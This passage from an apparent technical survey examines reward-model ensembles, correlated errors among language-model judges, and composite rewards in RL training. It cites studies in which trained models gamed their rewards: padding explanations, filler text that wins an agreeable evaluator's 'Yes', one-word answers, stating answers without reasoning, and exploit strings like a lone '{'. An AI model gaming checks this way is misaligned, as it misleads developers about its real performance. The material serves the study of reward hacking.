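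A related bound limits the *regret*, the gap in target quality between the best of the K answers and the one selected, to 2√(2v log K). A large regret does not by itself mean overoptimization, because the selected answer may be much better than a random one and still fall short of the best in the batch.

Both bounds are loose. In simulations that satisfied all the assumptions, the average overstatement was at most 56% of its bound, and the average regret was at most 12% of its bound. The square-root growth is also an upper limit, so an actual system's overstatement may grow more slowly. Afrin and Shihab show that the rate is exact only for the largest error among many answers with independent, normally distributed errors, and the selected answer may not be the one with the largest error.

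The bounds don't require the K answers to be independent, but the answers' errors must average zero and be sub-Gaussian during the search. If the search uses earlier scores to choose what to try next, the errors must still meet this condition given everything tried so far. Reinforcement learning can easily break the condition, because it moves the system towards answers that the components overrate. The bounds therefore apply to a limited search among answers and provide no guarantee for a system that keeps training against the same ensemble.

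### Rare errors that variance hides

The variance of an ensemble's error, measured on a sample, can be far too small to use as v when the worst errors are rare. Suppose the components share no error on 999 answers in 1,000 and all overrate the remaining one by 10 points. The variance of this error is about 0.1, which would give a bound of 1.2 points for K = 1,000. But 1,000 draws include at least one overrated answer 63% of the time, so the largest error in the batch averages about 6.3 points. To satisfy the sub-Gaussian condition, v would have to be about 7.2, which would give a bound of 10 points.

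*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that ensembles with identical pairwise correlations can differ in how often all their members fail together, so correlations don't solve this problem.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether selecting for high reward improves quality can depend on how likely extreme errors are. The probability of *light-tailed* errors falls at least exponentially as their size grows, while that of *heavy-tailed* errors falls more slowly. Suppose a reward is the sum of target quality and an independent error, and a system keeps only answers whose reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors are light-tailed enough and quality has no upper limit, raising the threshold increases average quality without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality has much lighter tails, average quality eventually falls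 back to its starting level as the threshold rises, because almost every answer above the threshold is there because of a huge error.

A KL penalty does not rule out exploitation when reward errors are heavy-tailed, because a system can very occasionally produce an extremely overrated answer, which raises its average reward a great deal while its KL divergence stays close to zero. A bounded reward prevents this particular failure. The median and the minimum can ignore an extreme error in a single component, but not one that all components share.

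Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A direct search for high-reward strings also found no exploit that would raise the average reward much for little KL divergence. Using the best string in 1% of outputs would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of about 13 nats.

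This is mildly reassuring for reward models of that period. But light-tailed rewards only suggest light-tailed errors, and a sample of 16,000 texts is unlikely to contain an exploit that appears once in a million texts. The favourable result also requires errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this. For example, a shared preference for length violates it if longer answers tend to be worse.

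### An audit with checkable answers

Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems whose final answers a program can check. They measured target quality with this exact check instead of another model's scores. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 320 problems, and five reward models from three families scored them. Afrin and Shihab used 120 problems to fit the aggregation rules, 80 to estimate error variances and 120 for the final comparison. They evaluated all 31 possible combinations of the five reward models, so the measured effect of adding models did not depend on which ones they chose.

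Scoring answers by the mean of five reward models instead of by a single model reduced the overstatement of the selected answer's quality by 0.107 on the audit's common scale (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139). The selected answer was correct 2.8 percentage points more often (interval 0.3 to 5.8). An ensemble can thus make the score overstate quality much less while improving the choice of answer only slightly.

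No aggregation rule was reliably better than the plain mean. With 32 answers to choose from, the mean selected a correct one for 12 of the 120 test problems. The minimum, a disagreement penalty and a set of weights designed to reduce error variance each did so for 13, but a difference of one problem is no evidence that one rule is better than another. The method of Zhao and colleagues selected a correct answer for 11 problems, and the reward model that performed best on the fitting data did so for 9. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 44 of the problems, so every rule selected a wrong answer for most of the problems it could have gotten right.

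These results come from one task and one weak generator, which solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt. With so few correct answers to find, the audit had little power to distinguish the rules. Stronger generators make different mistakes, which might change the ranking of the rules. The audit also tested selection from only 32 answers, far too few to reveal exploits that occur once in thousands of outputs.

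Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn the theory into a guarantee for this task. They developed a certificate that replaces the sub-Gaussian condition with a fixed range of possible scores and estimates the error variance from pairs of answers to the same problem. The two anchors were the exact check and a separate reward model. The median variance estimate was 0.017, but with only 80 pairs, the certificate required an added safety margin of about 0.61. In all 855 combinations of reward models, rules and search sizes, the resulting limit was no tighter than the one the score range already implied. Shrinking the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs, each measured with both anchors.

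## How far real evaluators share errors, and whether optimization finds them

Researchers can count how often language models make the same mistakes on questions with known answers. Most of these counts use fixed test sets that no system has trained against, so they measure how often a panel of evaluators shares errors before optimization begins.

### Identical wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models from two public leaderboards. HuggingFace's leaderboard covers 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's HELM covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. This leaves out the questions that both got right, on which any two accurate models would agree.

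HELM's questions have three wrong options each, so two models that both answer wrongly would agree a third of the time if they chose at random. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choices. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated test-takers would agree more often than chance. But a panel whose members all make the same error fails whether the error comes from shared training data or a misleading question.

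With accuracy and other features held constant, sharing a developer raised two models' agreement by only about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on HELM. Accuracy made a larger difference on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than an average pair. Models from different developers can also make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer picked the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

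The most capable judges of 2026 also share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three developers, on 400 pairs of answers. They picked the better answer 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. Five small open-weight judges were right 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

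The higher correlation does not make the stronger panel more dangerous on this test, because at these rates two of the strong judges err together on about 5% of the pairs, compared with about 16% for two of the weak ones. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, however, the strong judges' accuracy was only 71% and their correlation was 0.60, so two of them would err together on about 21% of the pairs, slightly more than the weak judges' 19%.

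### Nine judges worth two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority label counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, compared with 1.96 for five of them.

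All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such pair would be expected. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of those, so all nine gave the same wrong label on 29 pairs. They also shared a tendency to see contradictions where people saw none.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the vote did worse than the best judge by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent errors, and the majority vote of these simulated judges was right about 94% of the time. Better ways of combining the real votes, such as weighting judges by their accuracy, closed at most 11% of this gap, even with access to the correct labels.

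Shared difficulty seemed to explain only 6.8% of the gap, but Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed. A pair that is easy for people can be hard for every language model, so shared difficulty, the mechanism Eckhardt and Lee described for programmers, may explain much more. Kohli also chose many pairs on which people disagreed, and some of the judges' "errors" on those pairs may be defensible readings. But human annotators had a comparable effective number of 5.79, so ambiguity alone is unlikely to explain why the judges err together.

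### How often a whole panel fails

A small example illustrates Chen's proof that pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the judges fail together. Suppose three judges score 100 bad answers, each judge wrongly accepts 10, and each pair of judges has exactly two of these errors in common. If every pair shares the same two, those two answers fool all three judges. If each pair shares a different two, no answer fools all three. The error rates and pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

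The better aggregation rule depends on which case holds. In the first case, requiring all three judges to accept lets through two bad answers, and so does a majority vote. In the second case, requiring all three lets through none, while a majority vote lets through six.

Chen measured this effect with 67 models and 330 mathematics problems. All the models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The prediction was accurate for two models but got less accurate as more were added. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%.

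Question format also affected how often all the models failed together. When 79 science questions were multiple-choice, each got a correct answer from at least one model. When Chen removed the options, every model failed on the same 10. A panel of language models graded the free-form answers, so grading errors may have affected this count. Still, reward models usually score free-form text, so the multiple-choice result would understate how often they share errors.

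A single correlation can also mix two kinds of mistake: rejecting good outputs and accepting bad ones. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports that the correlation between models' errors can differ between good and bad cases. A low correlation between evaluators' mistaken rejections of good outputs does not protect against exploits, because exploits are bad outputs that evaluators accept.

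### Shared errors in numerical estimates

Rewards are numbers, so averaging them can cancel errors in a way that voting cannot. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested how much averaging helps on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and measured errors in powers of ten.

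When a model answered the same question repeatedly, most of its error was the same each time. This repeated error made up 91% of the error variance for the median model, so averaging thirty answers reduced the error by only 1.7%. If the errors had averaged zero on each question, averaging would have reduced the error by between 74% and 79%.

Different models also erred in the same direction on the same questions. All of them overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, pulling their answers towards roughly a million. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this trend, the models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. Errors were not detectably more correlated within model families than between them. Sharing a developer also had a small effect in Kim and colleagues' data. Together, these results suggest that choosing components from different developers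 adds little independence.

Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams made of copies of each model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a team made of copies of its best model. Three rounds of debate cut the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged, so the agents' agreement after debating was no evidence that they were right. However, most of the models were small, and they were estimating quantities rather than judging answers.

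### Training against a panel

These measurements don't show whether a system in training would find the shared errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters wrote solutions, and an evaluator answered the question "Is the answer correct?" without seeing the reference answer. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes". When the same Qwen model was the evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as quickly as when the reward came from checking answers exactly.

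Much longer training reversed the gain. The reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The solutions repeated the final answer and filled with empty phrases about the only logical conclusion. The researchers attribute this to the evaluator's tendency to agree with whatever a text asserts.

They then used a panel of four evaluators: the Qwen model itself and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward was the average of the four logarithms. It rose more smoothly than the single evaluator's reward, but the same late collapse followed. The system again learned formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly, much as the long summaries and lists had persisted under Eisenstein and colleagues' pretrain ensembles.

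The averaging rule penalized a single confident objection more than a plain average would have. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives 0.01, the plain average is 0.75, but averaging the logarithms corresponds to a probability of only 0.31. The exploits got through despite this penalty. The experiment did not test taking the minimum score, and all four evaluators were small models by 2026 standards, so a stronger or more cautious panel might have resisted exploitation for longer.

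### Errors that overrate

A component can rate outputs too high or too low. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of these two errors on a task where a program can compute the target quality of every output exactly. Security policies allowed or blocked an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain. A language model with 4 billion parameters had to explain each decision by naming the features behind it.

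Because each policy is a program with only 124,416 possible inputs, a computer can list every smallest set of features that determines a decision. The exact reward is high when an explanation names such a set and little else. The researchers corrupted this reward in seven ways and trained the model for 150 steps on each corrupted version. They also scored the same outputs with the exact reward, without using those scores for training. Before training, they measured how often each corrupted version preferred the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error.

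| Checker | Flaw | Misranked pairs | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Decision only | Ignores the reasons | 50.4% | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores superfluous features | 20.8% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores superfluous features | 13.2% | 0.692 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads 5% of features | 4.3% | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | Misreads 15% of features | 14.3% | 0.678, 0.648 |
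| Noise, 30% | Misreads 30% of features | 30.8% | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 3.0% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one rule | 2.3–4.2% | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Extracts the features itself | 9.0% | 0.865 |

The true score before this training was 0.731. Where a row gives two numbers, they come from two training runs. The judge's misranking rate comes from the policies used in training, and the other rates come from a separate set of test explanations.

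The sufficiency checker tests only whether the named features together settle the decision. An explanation that names eight features when only three matter passes, and the model learned to pad its explanations this way. On new policies, the checker's score reached 0.940 in the first run while the true score fell to 0.667. The recall-only checker, which measures how many of the relevant features an explanation names, led to the same padding.

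The decision-only checker soon gave every explanation full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps taught the model nothing. The outdated policy gave wrong scores but mostly ranked explanations correctly, and training against it did no measurable harm. The language-model judge slightly underrated explanations but rarely misranked them, and the result of training against it matched the exact checker's.

Arunkumar and colleagues estimate that misranking did 2.3 times as much damage when a checker overrated explanations as when it underrated them. An overrating checker gives the system a bad behaviour to move towards, while an underrating one mostly fails to reward good behaviour. The estimate covers only training steps in which scores differed within a group of outputs. The sufficiency checker had far fewer such steps than the noisy checkers, so the difference would be smaller without this adjustment.

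Heavy noise also lowered the true score about as much as padding did. But the noisy checkers' own scores were below the true score, so a developer watching them would have seen a poor result, whereas the overrating checkers' scores indicated success. When the researchers repeated the experiment with other models and software, the sufficiency checker again did damage in all ten runs, but the damage exceeded two standard errors in only seven. The damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.218 in the original experiment, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

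These experiments used one checker at a time. Their results support combining an ensemble's scores with a cautious rule, such as taking the minimum, but they also suggest that training would exploit any overestimates that all the components share.

### Accuracy and resistance to exploitation

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which flaws a system exploits first. Their judges compared mathematics answers with a reference answer, yet some accepted a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct. For 14 such patterns, the researchers calculated the *exposure* before training:

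exposure = outputs per step × share of outputs that use the pattern × share of problems on which the judge accepts it.

Exposure is the expected number of rewards that a pattern receives in one training step. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. All 12 runs used hard problems, on which an accepted exploit is often the only rewarded answer in its group and therefore receives a large advantage.

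A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether it would be exploited. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was made from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in only one. Lyu and colleagues had to teach the system the exploit patterns first, because only 19 of its 174,760 original responses contained any. Without this teaching, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. Their results show which available exploit wins, but not how quickly a system would discover one on its own.

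The formula also applies to a panel that rewards an output only when every judge accepts it. Suppose 2% of a system's 256 outputs per step are a lone "{", and one judge accepts it on 60% of problems. The exposure is then 3.1, and the lowest exposure at which any pattern was exploited in the main runs was 1.92. Adding a second judge that independently accepts it on 20% of problems reduces the exposure to 0.6. If the second judge instead accepts it on the same problems as the first, the exposure stays at 3.1.

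A pattern with low exposure at the start can still be exploited later. In three additional runs, a pattern that started with an exposure between 0.89 and 1.46 displaced the first exploit because the judge accepted that pattern more often. Blocking the easiest exploit may therefore only delay the next one.

Fixed tests can also become outdated as a system improves. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of rewards based on automatic checks. In one case, a checker without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong generator's. In another, a reward model withstood direct attacks on its inputs, but a system trained against it still exploited it.

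### Mixing different kinds of evaluator

Many of the panels discussed so far consisted of language models with similar training. An exact check, a learned model and a human label work differently, so they plausibly share fewer errors, but this depends on how the components differ.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language-model judges with two classifiers that return only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The language models shared most of the classifiers' most confident errors, even though the classifiers don't write out reasoning. On the most confident errors of one classifier, Jev, the language models gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if the errors had been independent. For the other classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Passing uncertain cases from a classifier to a language model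 improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with the best cut-off for each dataset.

Some of these shared errors may reflect unwritten rating conventions that the human raters followed. The second classifier is also a modified Qwen language model, so the two kinds of judge differ more in output than in origin. The study shows that a different output format is not enough to prevent shared errors, but it did not test exact checks.

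Judges can also share an error through their instructions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges that followed a list of criteria preferred a trained system's answers to the original system's, while judges without the list preferred the original's. Drawing judges from several model families does not correct for criteria missing from the list.

Mixing judges of different strength increases independence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, adding five weak judges to six strong ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83 and the majority vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three best judges alone reached 93.3%. The weak judges added independence but also made more errors individually, and the study did not train a system against either panel.

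Exact checks and language models often err in opposite directions. Gupta and Joshi report a test on mathematics problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Combining the two would not necessarily help. If an answer must pass both, the judge can only add rejections of correct answers, because the rule already blocks every wrong answer in the test. If passing either is enough, the combination accepts every wrong answer that the judge accepts.

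Combining different kinds of checks is more useful when each kind has gaps. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that hidden tests and language-model judges both helped detect reward hacking by programming agents, but both had limitations. On clearly specified problems, no outright hack passed all the hidden tests, but this finding does not cover programs that rely on heuristics. Hidden tests may also miss part of the required behaviour.

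Human labels may not be independent of a learned reward model either, since new labellers may share the biases of the people whose labels trained it. None of these studies compared a system trained against a mixed panel with one trained against an equally accurate panel of a single kind, so the idea that mixed panels better resist optimization is still an assumption.

The closest evidence comes from a further test in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. The researchers went back to a single evaluator and showed it the correct answers to a small share of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run when the evaluator had answers to 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it had answers to 1%. The evaluator was still a language model, but on those problems it had a reference that didn't depend on its own judgment.

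The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few known answers were enough. On a problem without a known answer, persuading the evaluator to raise its probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the reward by only about 0.1. On a problem with a known answer, a wrong solution that receives a "Yes" probability of 0.001 scores 6.9 points lower than a correct one that receives 0.99. One such loss can therefore outweigh dozens of small gains from persuasion. A reward of only 0 or 1 would not have this effect, and might require more known answers.

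## Components that measure different things

The evaluators in the previous section mostly judged the same thing, whether an answer was right. In a composite reward, a second component measures something the first leaves out, rather than making the first one's measurement more accurate. Removing one of five helpfulness models makes the average score noisier, but if a developer removes the format score from a mathematics tutor's reward, nothing measures format any more.

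The components of a composite reward can still provide redundancy, but only on outputs that more than one of them penalizes. The table shows which of the tutor's three components lower the score of each of three bad outputs.

| Bad output | Correctness | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rambling, unfinished attempt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong answer, short and well laid out | Yes | No | No |
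| Correct answer with invented reasoning, short and well laid out | No | No | No |

A broken length check would matter little for the rambling attempt, because two other components still lower its score. Only the correctness check lowers the score of the short wrong answer. The invented reasoning gets full marks even though every component works correctly, because none of them measures reasoning.

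### When a proxy leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that optimizing a proxy can be harmful when it omits something the designer cares about, even if it measures everything else perfectly. In their model, the designer cares about L attributes of the world, and utility rises with each of them. The proxy depends on only J of these attributes, where J < L. The attributes compete for limited resources, so every possible state s must satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. A machine keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

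If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the machine could raise the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. The designer's utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because users have limited attention, the squares of these four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality. Suppose, for illustration, that these two start at 1, the other two start at 7, and none of the four can fall below zero.

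| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises and then falls below its starting level. This can also happen with a faulty reward model, but here the proxy measures both of its attributes exactly.

Adding diversity to the proxy helps. The three included attributes then end at 5.8 each, for a utility of 17.3, which is better than the start, so omitting an attribute is not always harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it becomes harmful under two further conditions. First, the gains from trade-offs must eventually run out, so that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of utility, the possible states with at least that utility must form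 a closed and bounded set.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. For any level of utility, the attribute's floor can be set low enough that fully optimizing the proxy ends at or below that level. If well-being could fall to −10 in the example, and each step down freed a little more attention, the proxy with three attributes would end with a utility only slightly above 7.

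These assumptions fit language models loosely. Tone, detail and caution compete for space in a short answer, but training can often improve correctness and layout together. A KL penalty or early stopping also halts optimization long before the proxy reaches its maximum. So the theorem can't be used to predict whether a particular composite will do harm. But it shows that making the included components more accurate doesn't rule out harm, and that adding components may not be enough while even one important attribute is missing.

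The paper proposes two remedies. The first is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that every gain in the proxy raises true utility, but this requires a machine to preserve things that nobody has listed. The second is to revise the proxy as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. In the example, this is 1/(2 × the attribute's value). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement but only 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the proxy contains the right two attributes. Midway, all four sensitivities are 0.1, and from then on the omitted attributes have the higher sensitivities. A designer who stops the optimization or changes the proxy at that point keeps the utility of 20.

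Their guarantee for this procedure holds only if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the designer to react. The designer must also know which attributes currently matter most. If the machine might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups the paper with other arguments for limiting how strongly a system optimizes.

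### Penalties for two medical hacks

Designers often discover an omission when a trained system exploits it, and then add a component to the reward. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, did this for multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The prompt tells the model to reason in one marked section and answer in another. Earlier researchers had found two hacks in this kind of training. Some outputs stated the answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning, and others put the reasoning outside its section.

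Tarek and Beheshti's reward has a correctness term and a penalty for each hack:

reward = 1.0 · B − 0.5 · P(answer) − 0.3 · P(structure).

B is 1 for a correct choice in the right format, 0 for a wrong choice in the right format, and −1 if both are wrong. To calculate P(answer), a language model converts the reasoning section into a vector and compares it with the vectors of phrases such as "the correct answer is". The penalty is the highest cosine similarity among these comparisons, if it exceeds a threshold. Cosine similarity reaches 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. P(structure) is a fixed penalty for having too many words before the reasoning section.

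The penalties fill a gap in the reward by lowering the scores of outputs that the correctness term would accept, but they don't necessarily remove the incentive to hack. The definition of B doesn't specify the reward for a correct choice in the wrong format. If a correct answer without reasoning still receives the full 1.0, a similarity of 0.8 lowers its reward by 0.4 to 0.6, which is more than honest reasoning receives when it leads to a wrong choice.

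The researchers trained two models with 3 billion parameters on 1,000 questions and tested them on 200 questions from the same exam collection and 200 other health questions. The table compares models trained with and without the penalties.

| Model and questions | Hacking, without | Hacking, with | Accuracy, without | Accuracy, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, same exams | 23% | 5% | 34% | 40% |
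| Qwen, other questions | 45% | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Llama, same exams | 11% | 6% | 41% | 42% |
| Llama, other questions | 32% | 36% | 20% | 15% |

With 200 questions per test, only the two drops in Qwen's hacking rate are clearly too large to be due to chance. Llama hacked slightly more on the unfamiliar questions and got fewer of them right.

Tarek and Beheshti did not test for new hacks and leave a broader range to future work. Their hacking rate counts the outputs that the penalties' own detectors flag, so it would also fall if the model had learned to avoid detection. The structural penalty, for example, does not cover any text after the reasoning section. Padding the reasoning section with filler might also make it less similar to the listed phrases.

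The two other evaluations are inconclusive. In a survey, 15 people preferred the penalized Llama model's answers to those of the original model, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the penalties from that of the rest of the training. The reported margin, more than five to one, is also inconsistent with the reported significance test. When two language-model judges scored the penalized model's answers for reward hacking, their scores were uncorrelated.

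### Full marks for one word

A composite reward can fail even if every component works and an answer must satisfy all of them. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on IFTrain, a public dataset of user requests combined with constraints that a program can check. A constraint might limit how often a word appears or require nested quotation marks. The reward was 1.0 if an answer satisfied all its constraints and 1/256 otherwise, but no constraint tested whether the answer did what the user asked.

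By step 180, the reward had reached its maximum, and the median length of answers to held-out prompts had fallen from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, the median was 18. One prompt was for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word repeated more than four times. The system answered "China" and received full marks. Another prompt contained a counting problem in algebra and a constraint on nested quotation marks. The system answered with a list of numbers in quotation marks, running up to 427.

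The components could be exploited in largely the same ways, because a one-word answer can satisfy many constraints on wording at once. More constraints of this kind would catch some short answers by chance, for example if one set a minimum length, but they would still not test whether an answer addressed the request.

Goldstein and colleagues compared the IFTrain run with training on their own dataset, LIFT-Train. Its prompts ask for a document on a given topic, and its reward is a weighted sum that includes content requirements checked by a language-model judge. During training on LIFT-Train, the median answer length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no answer at any point scored at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words, whereas 38% of answers did at step 390 of the IFTrain run.

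Part of the difference in length comes from the tasks, since a document is usually longer than a reply in a chat. The researchers therefore trained on a version of LIFT-Train without document outlines, whose prompts look more like IFTrain's, and again the answers did not collapse. The topics still differed, so this control is imperfect. Scores on two outside benchmarks of instruction following changed only slightly, falling by 1.8 and 0.8 points after training on IFTrain and rising by 0.9 and 0.3 after training on LIFT-Train.

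The content judge was unreliable. Human annotators checked 305 of its cases and found 78 in which the text failed the requirement, and the judge had accepted 45 of those. The formula can also give substantial reward to a document with the right formatting but no meaningful content, though Goldstein and colleagues claim that such a document earns almost nothing. Outline constraints receive 10% of the weight, and the remaining 90% covers content as well as word counts and similar checks. If half of that group tests content, a document that fails only the content requirements still earns 0.55.

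Even so, this weak measure of the missing attribute seems to have protected the system better than exact measures of the other attributes did. The protection may not last. Experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues suggest that training tends to exploit a judge that overrates outputs, and 390 steps may have been too few for that to happen.

### Components on different scales

A composite that covers every attribute can still behave like a single reward if one component supplies nearly all the training signal. This easily happens in *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a widely used form of the group-based training that SignCert-PO builds on. With several components, GRPO adds up each answer's scores and calculates

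advantage = (answer's total − group's mean total) / standard deviation of the group's totals.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) calculates how closely the advantage follows each component. If the components are uncorrelated, the correlation between a component and the advantage is the component's standard deviation divided by that of the total. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first component has little effect on training. A designer's weights can therefore be misleading about how much each component matters. *What Broke & Why* warns that a component with a large variance can dominate a sum even if its weight is small.

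Ichihara and colleagues saw the effect when they trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward component measured accuracy and the other measured readability, and the readability scores varied more. A Llama model trained with GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually it stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. The model's accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and a separate judge preferred its output to the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

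To fix this, they normalize each component separately before adding them, by subtracting the component's average over the group and dividing by its standard deviation. This raised the preference rate to 68.8%. *Two is better than one* (2026) also found that normalizing after adding let the component with the larger scale dominate. In that case, it had roughly ten times the effect on the model's updates.

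*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same procedure, then rescales the summed advantages across the whole batch of prompts. The paper gives another reason for this procedure. Suppose a group has two answers and two pass-or-fail components, and one answer passes neither. GRPO gives the other answer an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one component or both, while GDPO gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both.

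Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) propose CorrGRPO, which changes only the denominator of the GRPO formula. The variance of the total reward is the sum of all the covariances among its components, including each component's covariance with itself. A component with a large scale can dominate this sum. In Hu and colleagues' example with three components, one supplies 91.1% of it. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations, which do not depend on scale, and divides by the square root of their sum.

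The table compares the three methods on one prompt with four answers. Correctness is 0 or 1, and readability runs from 0 to 10. The GDPO column leaves out the final rescaling, which would not change any sign here.

| Answer | Correctness | Readability | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, readable | 1 | 8 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 2.47 |
| Correct, hard to read | 1 | 2 | −0.82 | 0 | −1.77 |
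| Wrong, readable | 0 | 8 | 0.82 | 0 | 1.77 |
| Wrong, hard to read | 0 | 2 | −1.15 | −2.00 | −2.47 |

The totals of the four answers are 9, 3, 8 and 2, with a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 3.04. GRPO therefore makes the readable wrong answer more likely and the correct but difficult one less likely. In GDPO, each component contributes +1 or −1, so correctness counts as much as readability and the two mixed answers have an advantage of zero. The components are uncorrelated in this group, so CorrGRPO divides by √2. Every advantage is about twice as large as in GRPO but keeps its sign, so the readable wrong answer still becomes more likely.

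CorrGRPO changes the size of each group's update but not its direction. This can still affect what a model learns, because some prompts then count for more than others. In programming tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with CorrGRPO solved an average of 51.5% of the problems on four benchmarks, compared with 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO. The reward for these tasks gave the most weight to passing all the tests, so the total already favoured correct programs. Hu and colleagues caution that their method does not correct a misspecified reward.

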